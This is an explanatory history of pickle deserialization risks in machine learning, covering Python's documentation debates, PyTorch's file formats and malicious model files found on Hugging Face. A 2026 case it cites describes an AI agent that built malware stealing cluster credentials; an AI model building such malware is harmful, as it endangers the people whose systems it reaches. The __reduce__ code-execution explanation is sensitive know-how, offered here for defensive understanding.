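# Why loading model files was long treated as harmless by machine-learning practitioners

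## What a model file contains and what loading it does

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving a program's objects to a file and loading them back. Machine-learning researchers have used it for years to store and share trained models. A pickle file can contain commands as well as data, and Python runs those commands when it loads the file. Anyone who loads a stranger's model in this format may therefore be running that stranger's code. Python's documentation has included a warning about this since the early 2000s, but for years practitioners loaded model files with little caution.

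### Weights, code and checkpoints

A model consists of code and numbers. The code, called the architecture, specifies the model's calculations and their order. The numbers are its weights, which usually start at random values and are adjusted in training, over many rounds of examples, until the model's answers are good enough. Programs store weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers in one or more dimensions. In PyTorch, the main library for developing models, a table called the state dict links the name of each part of a model to its tensor.

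*Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial, prints the state dict of a small image classifier. The state dict is a table with ten entries. One entry, `conv1.weight`, is a tensor of 6 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 450 numbers, and all ten together contain 62,006. A large language model has billions of weights, but its state dict is the same kind of table, and neither table contains code.

While a model trains, it is held in the computer's working memory and disappears when the program stops. Training can take weeks, so researchers save the model to disk at intervals in case a machine fails. To resume training, a researcher needs the weights and the running records of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The researcher also wants to know the number of completed passes through the data and the last measured error. A file that holds some or all of this is called a checkpoint.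 Inkawhich notes that a checkpoint for resuming training is often two to three times the size of the model alone. Testing or using the model requires only the weights.

Other people want the file as well, because training from scratch is expensive. Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for publishing and downloading models, hosted more than 1.8 million of them when *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how people exchange models. Publishing the weights also lets a developer share a trained model while keeping the training data and methods private.

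The architecture code is usually distributed separately, often in a library that both the sender and the recipient have installed. The recipient builds an empty model from the code and copies the saved weights into it. PyTorch can also save a whole model object in one call, but even then the file holds only a reference to the code's location, and Inkawhich warns that such files can break when somebody reorganizes the project. Practitioners who knew how saving worked therefore had some reason to think that a model file contained no code, though it was a poor reason because of how pickle rebuilds what it has saved.

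### Describing values and giving instructions

Serialization converts objects in a program's memory into bytes that can be stored on a disk or sent across a network. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. In pickle, these are usually called pickling and unpickling.

JSON, a text format common on the web, stores data by describing values. For example, a table that links the name "a" to 1 and "b" to 2 is written `{"a": 1, "b": 2}`. A JSON reader supports a handful of types, such as numbers, text, lists and tables. Whatever bytes it receives, it either builds something out of those types or reports an error. The manual page for Python's *pickle* module says that reading untrusted JSON "does not in itself create an arbitrary code execution vulnerability", meaning a way for an attacker to run any code they choose. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the reader or a program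 that uses the values unsafely afterwards, but the format itself provides no way to make the reader run code.

A value format leaves some things out. JSON cannot store an object of a type that the programmer invented, or record that two names refer to the same piece of memory. The second limitation matters for tensors. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* gives an example with a tensor of the numbers 1 to 9 and a second tensor that is a view of the even ones. After the pair is saved and reloaded, doubling the numbers in the second tensor also changes them in the first, because the two still share the same storage. If the pair had been saved as two plain lists of numbers, changing one would not affect the other.

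Pickle keeps such connections because a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order. This lets it save things that a list of values could not capture. Python's manual gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line and remembers its place. The open file is a live link to the operating system and cannot be stored in the pickle, so the programmer supplies a routine that reopens the file at loading time and skips ahead to the right line. Loading has to run this code for the object to work.

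The two kinds of format are ends of a scale. Kellas and colleagues consider a format less secure the more its operations can do. Near the safe end they put safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a safetensors file as a short JSON header followed by raw blocks of numbers, with nothing in it to execute. TensorFlow's SavedModel format and the exchange format ONNX lie further along because some of their operations can be abused in particular settings, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks. Pickle, which permits nearly any operation, is at the far end.

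### A file that prints a line

This short Python example shows how pickle is normally used and the problem with it. `dumps` turns an object into bytes, and `loads` rebuilds it.

```python
import pickle

numbers = {"a": 1, "b": 2}
pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(numbers))      # gives back {"a": 1, "b": 2}

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This line came from the file.",))

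pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(Greeting()))   # prints the line
```

For the dictionary of two numbers, the bytes amount to instructions to make an empty table, put 1 under "a", and put 2 under "b". Python follows them, returns the table, and does nothing else.

The `Greeting` object is different because its class defines a method called `__reduce__`, which lets the author of a class decide how its objects are saved to a pickle and rebuilt. In its basic form, the method returns a function and its arguments. When saving the object, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and arguments into the file. When loading the file, Python finds the function by name, calls it with those arguments, and treats the result as the rebuilt object. Here the function is `print`, so loading the bytes prints a line of text. The load returns `None`, Python's empty value, because that is what `print`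 returns. The bytes don't refer to the `Greeting` class, so the machine that loads them doesn't need to have it.

Van Rossum and Peters (2003) state the rule in *PEP 307*, a design document for the pickle format: "Unpickling invokes `function(*arguments)` to create an initial object". The rule covers any function the loader can find by name. Legitimate libraries rely on it. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads weights from disk, a sensible way to restore a tensor. The loader handles that call the same way it handles the call to `print`.

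A pickle file can run an attacker's code even though pickle stores functions by name only. The file cannot contain a new function, so the attacker can call only what the victim's machine already has. But every Python installation has functions that run text as Python code, and others that pass a command to the operating system. The attacker names one of these and supplies a program as the argument. This takes only one call, whereas attackers in PHP and Java have often had to string together fragments of code already present in the victim's program, known as a gadget chain.

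The victim may also notice nothing. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by adding a call to a pickled sentence. Loading the file prints a taunt and then returns the original sentence intact. If the added call had been silent, the reader would have seen only the sentence. *Never a dill moment*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, does the same with an existing PyTorch model. Its demonstration code lists the files in the current folder and sends them to a remote server as the model loads.

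PyTorch files work this way because `torch.save` and `torch.load` use pickle by default. Since version 1.6, a PyTorch file has been a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch, the archive normally stores the raw numbers in separate entries, alongside a pickle called `data.pkl` that records how to assemble them into tensors and tables. Nearly all the bytes in a large model's file are therefore plain numbers, and the pickle, which is the part that can run code, takes up very little of the file.

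PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict, but this does not protect the person who loads the file. That person calls `torch.load` on the file before passing the resulting table to the model, so any harmful call in the file runs before anything checks whether the file holds a state dict. PyTorch 2.6 changed `torch.load` to accept, by default, only a short list of functions and types suited to weights. Earlier versions had no such limit by default.

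### What an attacker gains

Code that starts this way runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. On a researcher's own machine, it can usually read every document the researcher can open, along with the passwords and access keys stored there. On a cluster, a group of machines that work on shared jobs, it can sometimes also reach shared storage and other people's models. Trail of Bits said that other people's models could also be exposed on cloud services that run customer-supplied models, if the service does not keep customers' jobs well apart. The firm also described a less noticeable attack, in which the added code could alter the model itself, and do so only on machines with a certain name or in a certain time zone.

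Kellas and colleagues report that malicious pickles on Hugging Face have gathered details of the host machine, stolen credentials and opened remote shells, which let an outsider type commands on the victim's computer. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the software-security company JFrog analyzes one such file, a PyTorch model that used `__reduce__` to connect to an outside address. JFrog found about 100 models with harmful payloads, but it is unclear how many of their makers meant harm. JFrog says that most of the code-running models it came across were researchers' tests, including one that only opened the calculator, and that the address the PyTorch model contacted belonged to a South Korean research network. JFrog also connected a decoy machine to the attacker's server, but it received no commands before the connection dropped a day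 later.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes files that are harder to explain as harmless. They had PyTorch's usual file extension, but loading them made the machine download and start software for controlling it remotely. Two were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), drawing on JFrog's research, describes a November 2026 case that shows what such code looks for on a cluster. A fake language model with two malicious pickles among its files collected the settings where server programs often keep their passwords, and the token that identifies a job to the cluster's management software. A second model from the same account, which had no pickles, searched for stored models. PyTorch's newer default blocks the pickles, and JFrog found no outside victim. The only machine known to have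 lost secrets was the attacker's own, which leaked an API key and a database password when it ran the code as a test.

An attacker who can run code on one machine can sometimes reach other systems. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they took over the machine, collected credentials for cloud services and clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. No pickle was reported in the attack, but anyone able to run code in the same place could have taken the same steps.

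The fact that a pickle can call a function was documented in 2003, along with a warning not to unpickle data from untrusted sources. This was nine years before the 2012 image-recognition results that brought deep learning into wide use. The people who later built deep learning's tools, and many who used them, were programmers who could easily consult Python's manual. Even so, many people treated loading a model as safe, and pickle became the standard way to share models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found it in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

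## Python's pickle warning, 2001 to 2019

Pickle could not store code objects, the compiled form of Python programs. The manual for Python 1.4, from 1996, presented this limit as a protection against malicious code, saying that "at least this avoids the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". But a pickle can still call functions that are already on the victim's machine.

### The bug report of 2001

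The manual still had the line about Trojan horses on 16 October 2001, when Tim Peters, one of Python's core developers, opened bug 471893 on the project's tracker. In *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, Peters (2001) passed on a complaint from the programmer Paul Rubin. The manual did not explain that loading a pickle could import modules and run constructors, the routines that set up new objects.

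Rubin joined the thread the same day. He agreed that anyone who loads a stranger's data should check the result before using it, but pointed out that a pickle can cause harm before the load returns. His test pickle ran the constructor of a toy class called `penguin`, but Python's own library had a class for reading newsgroups whose constructor connects to whatever address it receives. A hostile pickle could use that class to send a message out from behind a firewall.

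Pyro, a library for calling functions on other machines, unpickled data that arrived over the network, so a malicious client could take over the server. Python's Cookie module also had classes that unpickled browser cookies, which any visitor to a website can edit. The manual already advised against those classes, but the module's default name, `Cookie.Cookie`, pointed to one of them.

Rubin considered this a bug in the code. Jeremy Hylton, the core developer assigned to the report, replied that Rubin was asking for a new feature, because as far as he could tell nobody had ever required pickle to load untrusted data securely. He thought Pyro and the Cookie module were using pickle for something it was not meant to do. Rubin answered that wanting to load such data was natural and that the manual had led people to think it was safe. If the designer had intended otherwise, he said, the designer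 and the manual's writer had failed to communicate. By Rubin's account, Peters and Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, thought correcting the documentation was enough.

Some developers wanted to change the code. In the same thread, which Peters (2003) was still answering two years later, the core developer Barry Warsaw sided with Rubin and complained that Python had no built-in safe way to rebuild data from an untrusted source. Pickle was safe only if the programmer overrode an internal method. Marshal, a more primitive format that Python uses for its own compiled files, could not handle data structures that contain themselves. Warsaw proposed a flag that would make the unpickler refuse class instances. Hylton preferred a similar option, an unpickler that handled only built-in types such as numbers and lists. But he warned that calling any unpickler safe was a strong claim, and he wanted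 a design document and a thorough analysis of possible attacks first.

On 15 November Warsaw reported that he had rewritten the documentation and that the code would have to wait for Python 2.3, but pickle never got the flag.

### The Security section in Python 2.2

The rewritten page appeared with Python 2.2. In *A massive rewrite affecting both the pickle and cPickle module documentation*, Warsaw kept the claim about Trojan horses and listed it among the differences between pickle and marshal. He added a footnote cautioning that this did not necessarily make pickle secure and referring readers to a later section.

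The *Security* section of Python's documentation advised against ever unpickling a string of dubious origin, such as one read from a network connection. It explained that unpickling can create unexpected objects and "even potentially run methods of those objects", including their constructors. A footnote called the Cookie module's behavior a huge security hole.

Even the people writing the manual had trouble getting the facts right. In the first version he put online, Warsaw stated that the unpickler would not call a class's constructor. Rubin pointed out that a flag in the pickle determines whether it does, and that his penguin example relied on this. Warsaw had meant to fix the sentence but had forgotten.

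Most of the section was about defending a program that has to load untrusted pickles. The advice was to customize how the unpickler turns a name in the file into a class. In the `pickle` module, the programmer had to write a new version of the unpickler with a different `load_global()` method. This method would read the module and class names from the file, then either return a version of the class that the programmer considered safe or raise an error. In `cPickle`, a faster implementation in C, the programmer could instead supply a function called `find_global`, which received the two names and either returned a class or raised an error. Setting it to `None` prevented any class instances from being loaded. Warsaw conceded that the first method was a hack and told readers to consult the source code. He also cautioned that both methods used Python internals that might change.

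This advice was workable for someone building a network service, who would know which few classes to expect, but much harder to follow for someone who only wanted to open a file.

Python 2.2 also had a partial defense that needed no customization. Before calling a function named in a pickle, the unpickler checked whether somebody had marked it safe, either with a `__safe_for_unpickling__` attribute or through a central registry. According to the Security section, this prevented a pickle from making Python delete an arbitrary file.

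### Removing the safety checks

Van Rossum wanted to remove pickle's security checks. In *new features for 2.3?*, a January 2003 message to the developers' mailing list, he called them "pseudo security features" and described unpickling data from an untrusted source as "insane" (van Rossum, 2003). A developer of Webware, a set of tools for building websites, replied that Webware accepted pickles over the network and used `find_global` to admit only certain classes. The developer asked whether that hook would survive and whether it was safe.

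Van Rossum promised to keep the hook but would not call it safe. He said he hadn't written pickling with safety in mind, and that he doubted anyone had ever seriously looked for holes in it. Some holes might be accidents, such as a missing check for bad data, while others might be part of the design and impossible to fix without redesigning pickle.

Three weeks later van Rossum removed the checks. His notes on the change, under the username gvanrossum (2003), describe how they had failed. The `pickle` module had two instructions for creating an object from a class. For one, the unpickler checked only that the safety attribute existed, so a class marked as unsafe passed. For the other, it did not check the attribute at all. `cPickle` handled both correctly. Van Rossum also wrote that nobody had done enough analysis to call unpickling safe, and that no use of pickle justified the effort of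 doing so.

van Rossum and Peters set out the full argument in PEP 307, the design document that also describes how a pickle calls functions. The checks implied a guarantee that only an extensive audit of the code could support, and nobody had done one. Bugs in Python 2.2 made the checks easy to get around. Experts regularly find flaws even in high-quality implementations of widely used protocols, and pickle had received nothing like that attention. On the internet, they concluded, "it is better to know that you are using an insecure protocol" than to trust one that nobody has examined. Python 2.3 would therefore have a warning in place of the checks, and the warning applied to older versions as well.

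Events of the previous year supported the argument. In May 2002 Irmen de Jong, Pyro's author, ran Rubin's penguin pickle on a newer Python and got an error message. In *Pickle trojan security issue, fixed?*, de Jong (2002) asked whether the problem was solved, since Pyro was still unpickling whatever strings it received. Two months later, in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, Epler (2002) showed that in Python 2.1 and earlier a pickle could name any function and supply its arguments. Jeff Epler believed that version 2.2 had closed the hole, but PEP 307 contradicted him half a year later. Although both men understood the attack well, the checks had made de Jong hopeful and Epler confident that the problem was fixed.

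PEP 307's reasoning was weak because it weighed only two options, unreliable checks and no checks. Warsaw and Hylton had discussed a third in 2001, an unpickler that builds a few basic types and refuses everything else. Such a loader is much easier to audit than one that must decide which of thousands of functions are harmless. It would not have been hard to write, since the Python 3.0 manual, from December 2008, has an example that allows five built-in types in about twenty lines. Hylton was right that a short program can still have holes, and an allowlist is safe only if everything on it is safe. But Python's developers could have maintained and repaired one such loader for everybody. Instead, each programmer who needed one had to find the example and adapt it.

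The claim that no use justified the effort is also hard to accept. Rubin had named two programs that loaded strangers' pickles, one of them in Python's own library, and Webware's developer had brought up a third program three weeks before van Rossum wrote the note. Python's developers thought these programs shouldn't have been using pickle. That was defensible for the maintainers of a general-purpose language, and PHP's developers later took a similar position on their `unserialize` function. But it left safety entirely to the caller, and it worked only if the caller knew about the danger. PEP 307 claimed that knowing the protocol is insecure is a benefit, but only people who have read and understood the warning get that benefit.

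### What the new warning left out

Andrew Kuchling, another core developer, wrote the manual's new text and attached it to Rubin's old bug report in February 2003. He doubted that `find_global` still needed explaining, since nobody should be unpickling untrusted data. Peters disagreed. He wrote that every import the unpickler makes passes through one method, so a programmer who replaces that method still controls what a pickle can import. The explanation stayed, but in *Replace security material with a warning against unpickling untrusted data*, Kuchling changed the section's title from "Security" to "Subclassing Unpicklers".

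The same edit finally deleted the sentence about Trojan horses and also removed the statement that unpickling can run methods. The replacement described pickle as "not intended to be secure against erroneous or maliciously constructed data" and told readers never to unpickle data "received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source". The new warning was shorter and firmer than the old section, but it no longer explained what could happen. Kuchling added a similar warning to the page on marshal, a format van Rossum had said in January he would rather make bulletproof.

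By oversight, even the final version of the Python 2.7 manual still described safety checks that Van Rossum and Peters had removed in Python 2.3 because they gave a false sense of security. The checks applied to `__reduce__`, the method that lets a class choose the function a pickle will call. According to the manual, that function must be a class or carry a safety mark, and otherwise unpickling stops with an error. A careful reader who got that far could reasonably have concluded that a pickle was unable to call a function that runs system commands.

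### Moving the warning up the page

For its first seven years, the new warning appeared below a long comparison between pickle and marshal. In June 2010, a user complained in issue 9105, *pickle security note should be more prominent*, that the warning was on the second page, near the bottom of a chapter on how pickle relates to other modules, and wanted it on the first (techtonik, 2010). The developers who replied agreed, and one called the location "a bit odd". Another noticed that the section on pickle in Python's official tutorial had no warning.

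In October 2010, Georg Brandl, who looked after much of Python's documentation, moved the pickle warning to the top of the reference page (Brandl 2010, *pickle security note should be more prominent*). He did not think the tutorial needed a warning.

An old version of the Python tutorial, where many newcomers first learned how to save their data, introduced pickle as "an amazing module" that could convert almost any Python object to a string. It mentioned sending that string over a network to a distant machine, and called pickle the standard way to store objects for other programs to use. Stufft (2013) opened issue 18840, *Tutorial recommends pickle module without any warning of insecurity*, in August of that year to have the section rewritten around JSON or at least to add a warning.

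Fred Drake, a veteran Python developer, thought it was enough to point readers to the reference page. He said that users of Zope, a web platform, sent pickles over networks all the time and understood the risks. Donald Stufft replied that Zope's developers were not the people learning Python from the tutorial. Another participant argued that the tutorial had always assumed a competent programmer, though he supported adding a warning. Antoine Pitrou, a core developer, wrote that if pickle needed a warning, it did not belong in a tutorial.

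Pitrou's view prevailed, and in December 2013 he rewrote the tutorial section to teach JSON and reduced pickle to a short note. He described pickle there as "insecure by default" and explained that loading untrusted data "can execute arbitrary code, if the data was crafted by a skilled attacker". The last clause overstated the difficulty, since a few lines of Python are enough. Even so, the tutorial now described the danger more plainly than the reference page, where the warning stayed the same for nearly six more years.

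Issue bpo-37977 brought the reference page up to date in August 2019. Daniel Pope, who filed it as lordmauve (2019), wrote that new vulnerabilities from unpickling untrusted data were still appearing a few times a year. He had seen internal services at two employers that looked open to attack, and at both, people paid little attention to the pickles they exchanged over shared network drives. Researchers pass files around a laboratory in much the same way. Pope asked for a warning with simpler English, an explanation of how severe the problem was, links to safer tools, and a bigger red box.

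The developers accepted the new text the next day. The warning in *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security* (Pope, 2019) begins by stating in bold that pickle "is not secure". It says that a malicious pickle can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling", and it covers data that somebody may have tampered with as well as data from untrusted sources. For untrusted data it recommends formats such as JSON. It also suggests signing pickles with Python's `hmac` module, which detects changes using a secret key that the sender and recipient share. Rubin had proposed much the same for cookies in 2001. Signing suits two servers under one owner, but it does little for a person downloading a file from a stranger, because they share no key. Even with a key, the person would learn only that the file had arrived unchanged.

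### What a scientist would have read

Across these texts, the reference page's warning box did not mention running code until 2019, although other parts of the documentation did so earlier.

| Text | Where it appeared | Does it state that code can run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python 1.4 manual, 1996 | Pickle page | No, it suggests the opposite |
| Python 2.2 manual, 2001 | Security section, well down the page | In part: methods of the rebuilt objects |
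| Kuchling's warning, 2003 | Below the comparison with marshal; at the top after October 2010 | No |
| Python 3.0 manual, 2008 | Section near the end of the page | Yes, with a demonstration |
| Pitrou's note, 2013 | Tutorial | Yes |
| Pope's warning, 2019 | Top of the page | Yes |

A scientist who looked up how to save results in 2008 would have found a tutorial that recommended pickle warmly and without caution. The reference page for Python 2.5, Python documentation's *libpickle.tex*, advised that pickle "should always be the preferred way to serialize Python objects", then made three long points about the shortcomings of marshal before it gave a warning. The warning clearly told readers not to unpickle untrusted data, and anyone who obeyed it was safe. But "erroneous or maliciously constructed data" could easily suggest a crash or some wrong numbers, and the scientist would have had to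 decide whether a colleague's file counted as untrusted without knowing how serious the danger was. Python 3.0, released that December, had a better explanation, but it was too new for most scientific work.

By 2012 the warning came right after the introduction on the pickle reference page for Python 3, with its wording unchanged. The explanation was much further down, in a section called "Restricting Globals", which included a short pickle that makes Python run a system command. The tutorial still had no warning, so a scientist who learned pickle there and never opened the reference page would have seen only the recommendation to use it.

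In 2017 the tutorial finally had its note about arbitrary code. The warning box on the Python 3 reference page had changed only slightly, from "not intended to be secure" to "not secure". A comparison with JSON below it listed four differences: whether the format is text or binary, whether a person can read it, whether other languages can, and how many types it can store. The list left out security until Pope added it as a fifth difference in 2019. Until then, a scientist using the list to choose a format would have seen pickle's ability to store almost anything as its main advantage, with no hint that this also made it dangerous.

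## How PyTorch came to save models with pickle

PyTorch came out in January 2017 with `torch.save` and `torch.load`, which used pickle to save and load files. By then researchers had been pickling models for years in older Python libraries. PyTorch's direct ancestor, a Lua library called Torch, also had a `torch.save` function, which stored almost anything a user gave it. PyTorch's developers, led by a team at Facebook, kept using pickle and kept letting users save almost any object.

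### Theano and Pylearn2

Theano, from a laboratory at the University of Montreal, was one of the first Python libraries to run neural networks on graphics processors, and many people learned it from the laboratory's tutorials. *Getting Started*, in DeepLearningTutorials, begins with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, which the laboratory had pickled "for convenience". The reader downloads the file and opens it with `cPickle.load`, so one of the first things a newcomer to deep learning did was unpickle a file from the web. The file came from the people teaching the course and contained only images and labels, which any array format could have held. The tutorial later recommends pickling a model's arrays as the best way to save its parameters.

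Theano's manual was more cautious, but its concern was changes in code rather than attackers. Its advice survives in *Loading and Saving*, part of the documentation for Theano's successor, PyTensor. Pickle does not save the code of a class, so an object saved under one version of the class may fail under the next. The manual therefore accepts pickle for short-term uses, "such as temp files and network transfers", but advises saving only the underlying arrays for models worth keeping. In 2001, Python's manual had named network connections as a source of dubious pickles. For someone thinking only about changes in code, though, a network transfer was an easy case because the sender and the receiver probably had the same version.

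Some of these libraries already stored arrays separately from other objects. Theano's *pkl utils* describes a function, new in version 0.8, that writes a ZIP file containing each array in NumPy's format and a pickle of everything else. PyTensor's documentation suggests this format for sharing a model with people who don't have the library, since they can read the arrays with NumPy alone. Blocks, another library built on Theano, put pickles in a tar archive and had a separate function for loading just the parameters.

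Pylearn2, also built on Theano, could save a model after every pass through the data, with a backup in case the job crashed while writing. Users described their experiments in text files, where the tag `!pkl` loaded a pickle while the experiment was being set up. This let them start a new model from the parameters of an old one. Pylearn2's *Overview* counts one problem with saved models, how to record which dataset a model belongs to, among the tasks that were "not all that interesting" to its developers, "a bunch of machine learning grad students".

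The habit of saving models with pickle extended beyond one library. In *Saving Neural Network Model Weights Using a Hierarchical Organization*, danieltakeshi (2017), a researcher who trained models in TensorFlow, mentions having used pickle files for weights before looking for something better.

### Functions in Lua Torch's files

PyTorch grew out of Torch, and an early copy of Torch's saving code is still in the history of PyTorch's repository. Torch's manual page *Serialization* describes `torch.save` as a way to store arbitrary data structures "or share them with other people". The page has no warning about loading files shared by others.

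Torch's files could contain functions, as the source code in Torch's *File.lua* shows. For each object, `torch.save` writes a code for its type, such as number, string, table or function. To save a function, it converts the function into bytecode, the compact instructions that Lua's interpreter runs, and writes the bytecode to the file along with the values of any outside variables the function uses. `torch.load` reads the bytecode and turns it back into a working function.

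A Torch file could contain an entirely new function, but nothing in *File.lua* calls that function during loading. Pickle is nearly the reverse, since it can call existing functions during loading but cannot contain new ones. The function in a Torch file would run only when the program used it later, but this was not much protection, because people who load a model usually go on to run it. The loader also copies the stored fields onto the rebuilt model, so a function in the file could replace the model's own `forward` function, which users call to get an answer.

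Researchers who moved from Torch to PyTorch were used to a save function that accepted any object. In the forum thread *Serialization method which is same with the one in torch7*, one of them asks for a replacement for Torch's function that turned arbitrary objects into strings, and the whole answer is "python has pickling for this."

### Why PyTorch's developers chose pickle

The oldest surviving lines of the saving code in PyTorch's repository date from August 2016, five months before the public release. A PyTorch developer explained the choice of pickle in an early forum thread titled *Is new serialization format documented?* The person asking worked on a translation program, written in C, that read Torch's files, and wanted a specification so that it could read PyTorch's files too.

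The developer replied that Torch's programmers had written their serialization from scratch, whereas PyTorch relied on pickle. This made saving robust and consistent with Python's standards, but PyTorch's developers had less control over the format, and Lua could not read it. The developer did not think this was worth changing, because following even some of Torch's old conventions would make PyTorch harder to use for all Python users. For moving weights between languages, the developer suggested HDF5, an established format for scientific arrays. Nobody in the thread mentioned security.

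PyTorch's developers had sensible reasons to use pickle. It came with Python and could already save nested tables, user-written classes, and several references to one object. The developers only had to add support for tensors, and people who knew Python already knew how the rest worked.

PyTorch's developers did write a more limited loader for files saved by Torch. *Convert/import Torch model to PyTorch* announces this loader, `load_lua`, and lists what it can rebuild: tensors, numbers, tables, strings and the standard kind of Torch model, but not functions. Python has no built-in reader for Torch's files, so the developers had to decide which types to support and write code for each. They never had to make such a list when they used pickle.

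### Elhage's account of a research project

Nelson Elhage spent years as a software engineer outside machine learning and came to believe that pickle had almost no valid uses. After working in the field he still disliked it, but he no longer blamed its popularity on ignorance or laziness. He explains in *What's with ML software and pickles?* that researchers write programs to answer questions, expect most of their ideas to fail, and soon throw away much of their code, so effort spent designing a file format for it is mostly wasted.

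He illustrates this with an imaginary researcher testing a new architecture. It has settings for the number of layers, their types and sizes, and the calculations between them. Most of the parts are standard, but she has written some herself and keeps changing them. She needs to save each version as a file to send it to the cluster for training. The training job also has to save snapshots, since the cluster may interrupt it to make room for another job. Later she will reload the finished model and some of the snapshots to test them.

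A researcher sending models to a cluster can create each one as an ordinary Python object in her script and pickle it, and the cluster then unpickles it. She doesn't have to write the settings in JSON or a similar format, or write code that builds a model from them. The line that saves the model stays the same whether she changes one detail deep inside it or replaces the whole architecture, so she can easily generate many combinations of settings and submit them all.

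The resulting files are fragile, because a change to the researcher's code can make old ones unreadable. Elhage thinks this rarely matters at first, since most experiments are uninteresting and the researcher never opens their files again. For the rest, she can record which version of the code made each file and go back to that version. If she wants to preserve a few models for longer, she can usually add a small repair routine to the class.

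If the idea works, she has to keep more models for longer, and the fragility starts to slow her down. She then moves the settings into a small configuration class, pickles only that, and maintains a function that builds the model from it. But she is still experimenting, and adding a new field for every idea is tedious, so she lets the configuration hold a Python function, and later a function that can replace whole parts of the model. Those parts are as fragile as before, but the settled ones stay readable.

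### One call compared with a schema

A schema is a fixed description of what a file may contain. The example below adapts a small model, with two layers and 13 weights, from PyTorch's documentation. The researcher has given it her own activation function, the calculation applied to the numbers between the layers.

```python
import torch

def wobble(x):                           # her new activation function
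    return x + torch.sin(x)

class MyModule(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width=2, activation=torch.relu):
        super().__init__()
        self.l0 = torch.nn.Linear(4, width)
        self.l1 = torch.nn.Linear(width, 1)
        self.activation = activation

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.l1(self.activation(self.l0(x)))

model = MyModule(activation=wobble)

# With pickle
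torch.save(model, "run.pt")

# With a schema
ACTIVATIONS = {"relu": torch.relu, "wobble": wobble}

def describe(model):
    for name, function in ACTIVATIONS.items():
        if function is model.activation:
            return {"width": model.l0.out_features, "activation": name}

def build(d):
    return MyModule(d["width"], ACTIVATIONS[d["activation"]])
```

Pickle saves everything with one line. With the schema, `describe` produces `{"width": 2, "activation": "wobble"}`, which she can store as JSON, but she has to save the weights separately. If she wants a third layer the next day, she has to add a field to `describe` and `build` and choose a default for descriptions saved before the field existed. This is easy and takes perhaps ten minutes, but she has to do it again for every idea, including the ones she abandons that afternoon.

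Elhage describes why a developer using the schema might return to pickle. The `ACTIVATIONS` table maps names to functions, and Python's modules already do this for every function in the program. If the developer pickles the function, Python looks up the name, so she can delete the table.

The table also protected her, although she had not written it for that purpose. It has only two entries, so a malicious description can at worst use the activation field to select the wrong one or cause an error. A pickle has no such limit. Batchelder (2020) points out in *Pickle's nine flaws* that the unpickler cannot distinguish a class in the researcher's own project from a function that runs system commands, so attackers can use the same feature that saves her ten minutes.

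### Whole model or state dict

One of the two ways to save a PyTorch model is to save the whole object, as `torch.save(model, ...)` does in the example above. As the developer in *Is new serialization format documented?* explains, the pickle then contains the name of the model's class, such as `my_models.MyModel`, and the values stored in the object. The load fails if the researcher has since renamed `my_models.py`. If she has added a setting to the class, the model may load without it. Batchelder notes that this happens because unpickling normally skips `__init__`, the routine that would have filled in the setting.

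An early version of PyTorch's serialization module, *Source code for torch.serialization*, addressed this problem by putting a copy of the class's source code in the file whenever somebody saved a whole model. `torch.load` compared the copy with the current code and issued a warning if they differed. It could also write a patch for restoring the old version. PyTorch used the copy only for comparison and never ran it.

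The second way is `torch.save(model.state_dict(), ...)`, which saves only the table of names and tensors. For the small model, this table has four entries: a weight tensor and an offset tensor for each of the two layers. The researcher can rename her files and reorganize the class, and the table will still load as long as the tensors keep their names and sizes. PyTorch recommends this method "for compatibility reasons" and gives no other reason.

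The recommendation could also have led to a safer format. A state dict needs only a few types, and Elhage notes that most PyTorch files hold only lists and tables of strings and tensors. But `torch.load` handled both kinds of file, and for years users had no built-in way to make it accept only state dicts. Users who followed PyTorch's advice got files that survived changes in their code, but they still loaded strangers' files with unrestricted pickle.

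### Three file layouts

PyTorch's developers changed the layout of the file twice. At first it was a tar archive with four parts, which the forum thread lists: information about the system, the raw numbers, a description of the tensors, and a pickle. In February 2017 they replaced it with a single stream of pickles followed by the raw numbers. The ZIP archive came last. PyTorch 1.5.1 could already write it, but only on request, and version 1.6 made it the default in 2020. Saved this way, the state dict of the small model looks like this:

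```
run.pt
├── data.pkl       instructions for rebuilding the table
├── byteorder      order of the bytes in each number (since version 2.1)
├── data/
│   ├── 0          8 weights of the first layer, 32 bytes
│   ├── 1          2 offsets of the first layer, 8 bytes
│   ├── 2          2 weights of the second layer, 8 bytes
│   └── 3          1 offset of the second layer, 4 bytes
└── version
```

Pickle has a hook that lets a program store some objects elsewhere, and PyTorch uses it to keep the numbers out of `data.pkl`. During saving, Python calls a PyTorch function on each object it is about to pickle. If the object is a storage, the block of memory behind a tensor, the function returns a short label with the type of number, the name of the entry under `data/`, the device and the size. Only the label goes into `data.pkl`, which is otherwise an ordinary pickle. During loading, a matching PyTorch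 function uses the label to fetch the numbers.

The ZIP layout has practical advantages. According to PyTorch, each entry starts at a multiple of 64 bytes, and a program can wait to read the numbers until it needs them. If a file contains only a state dict, `data.pkl` records names, shapes and labels, which a JSON header could hold just as well.

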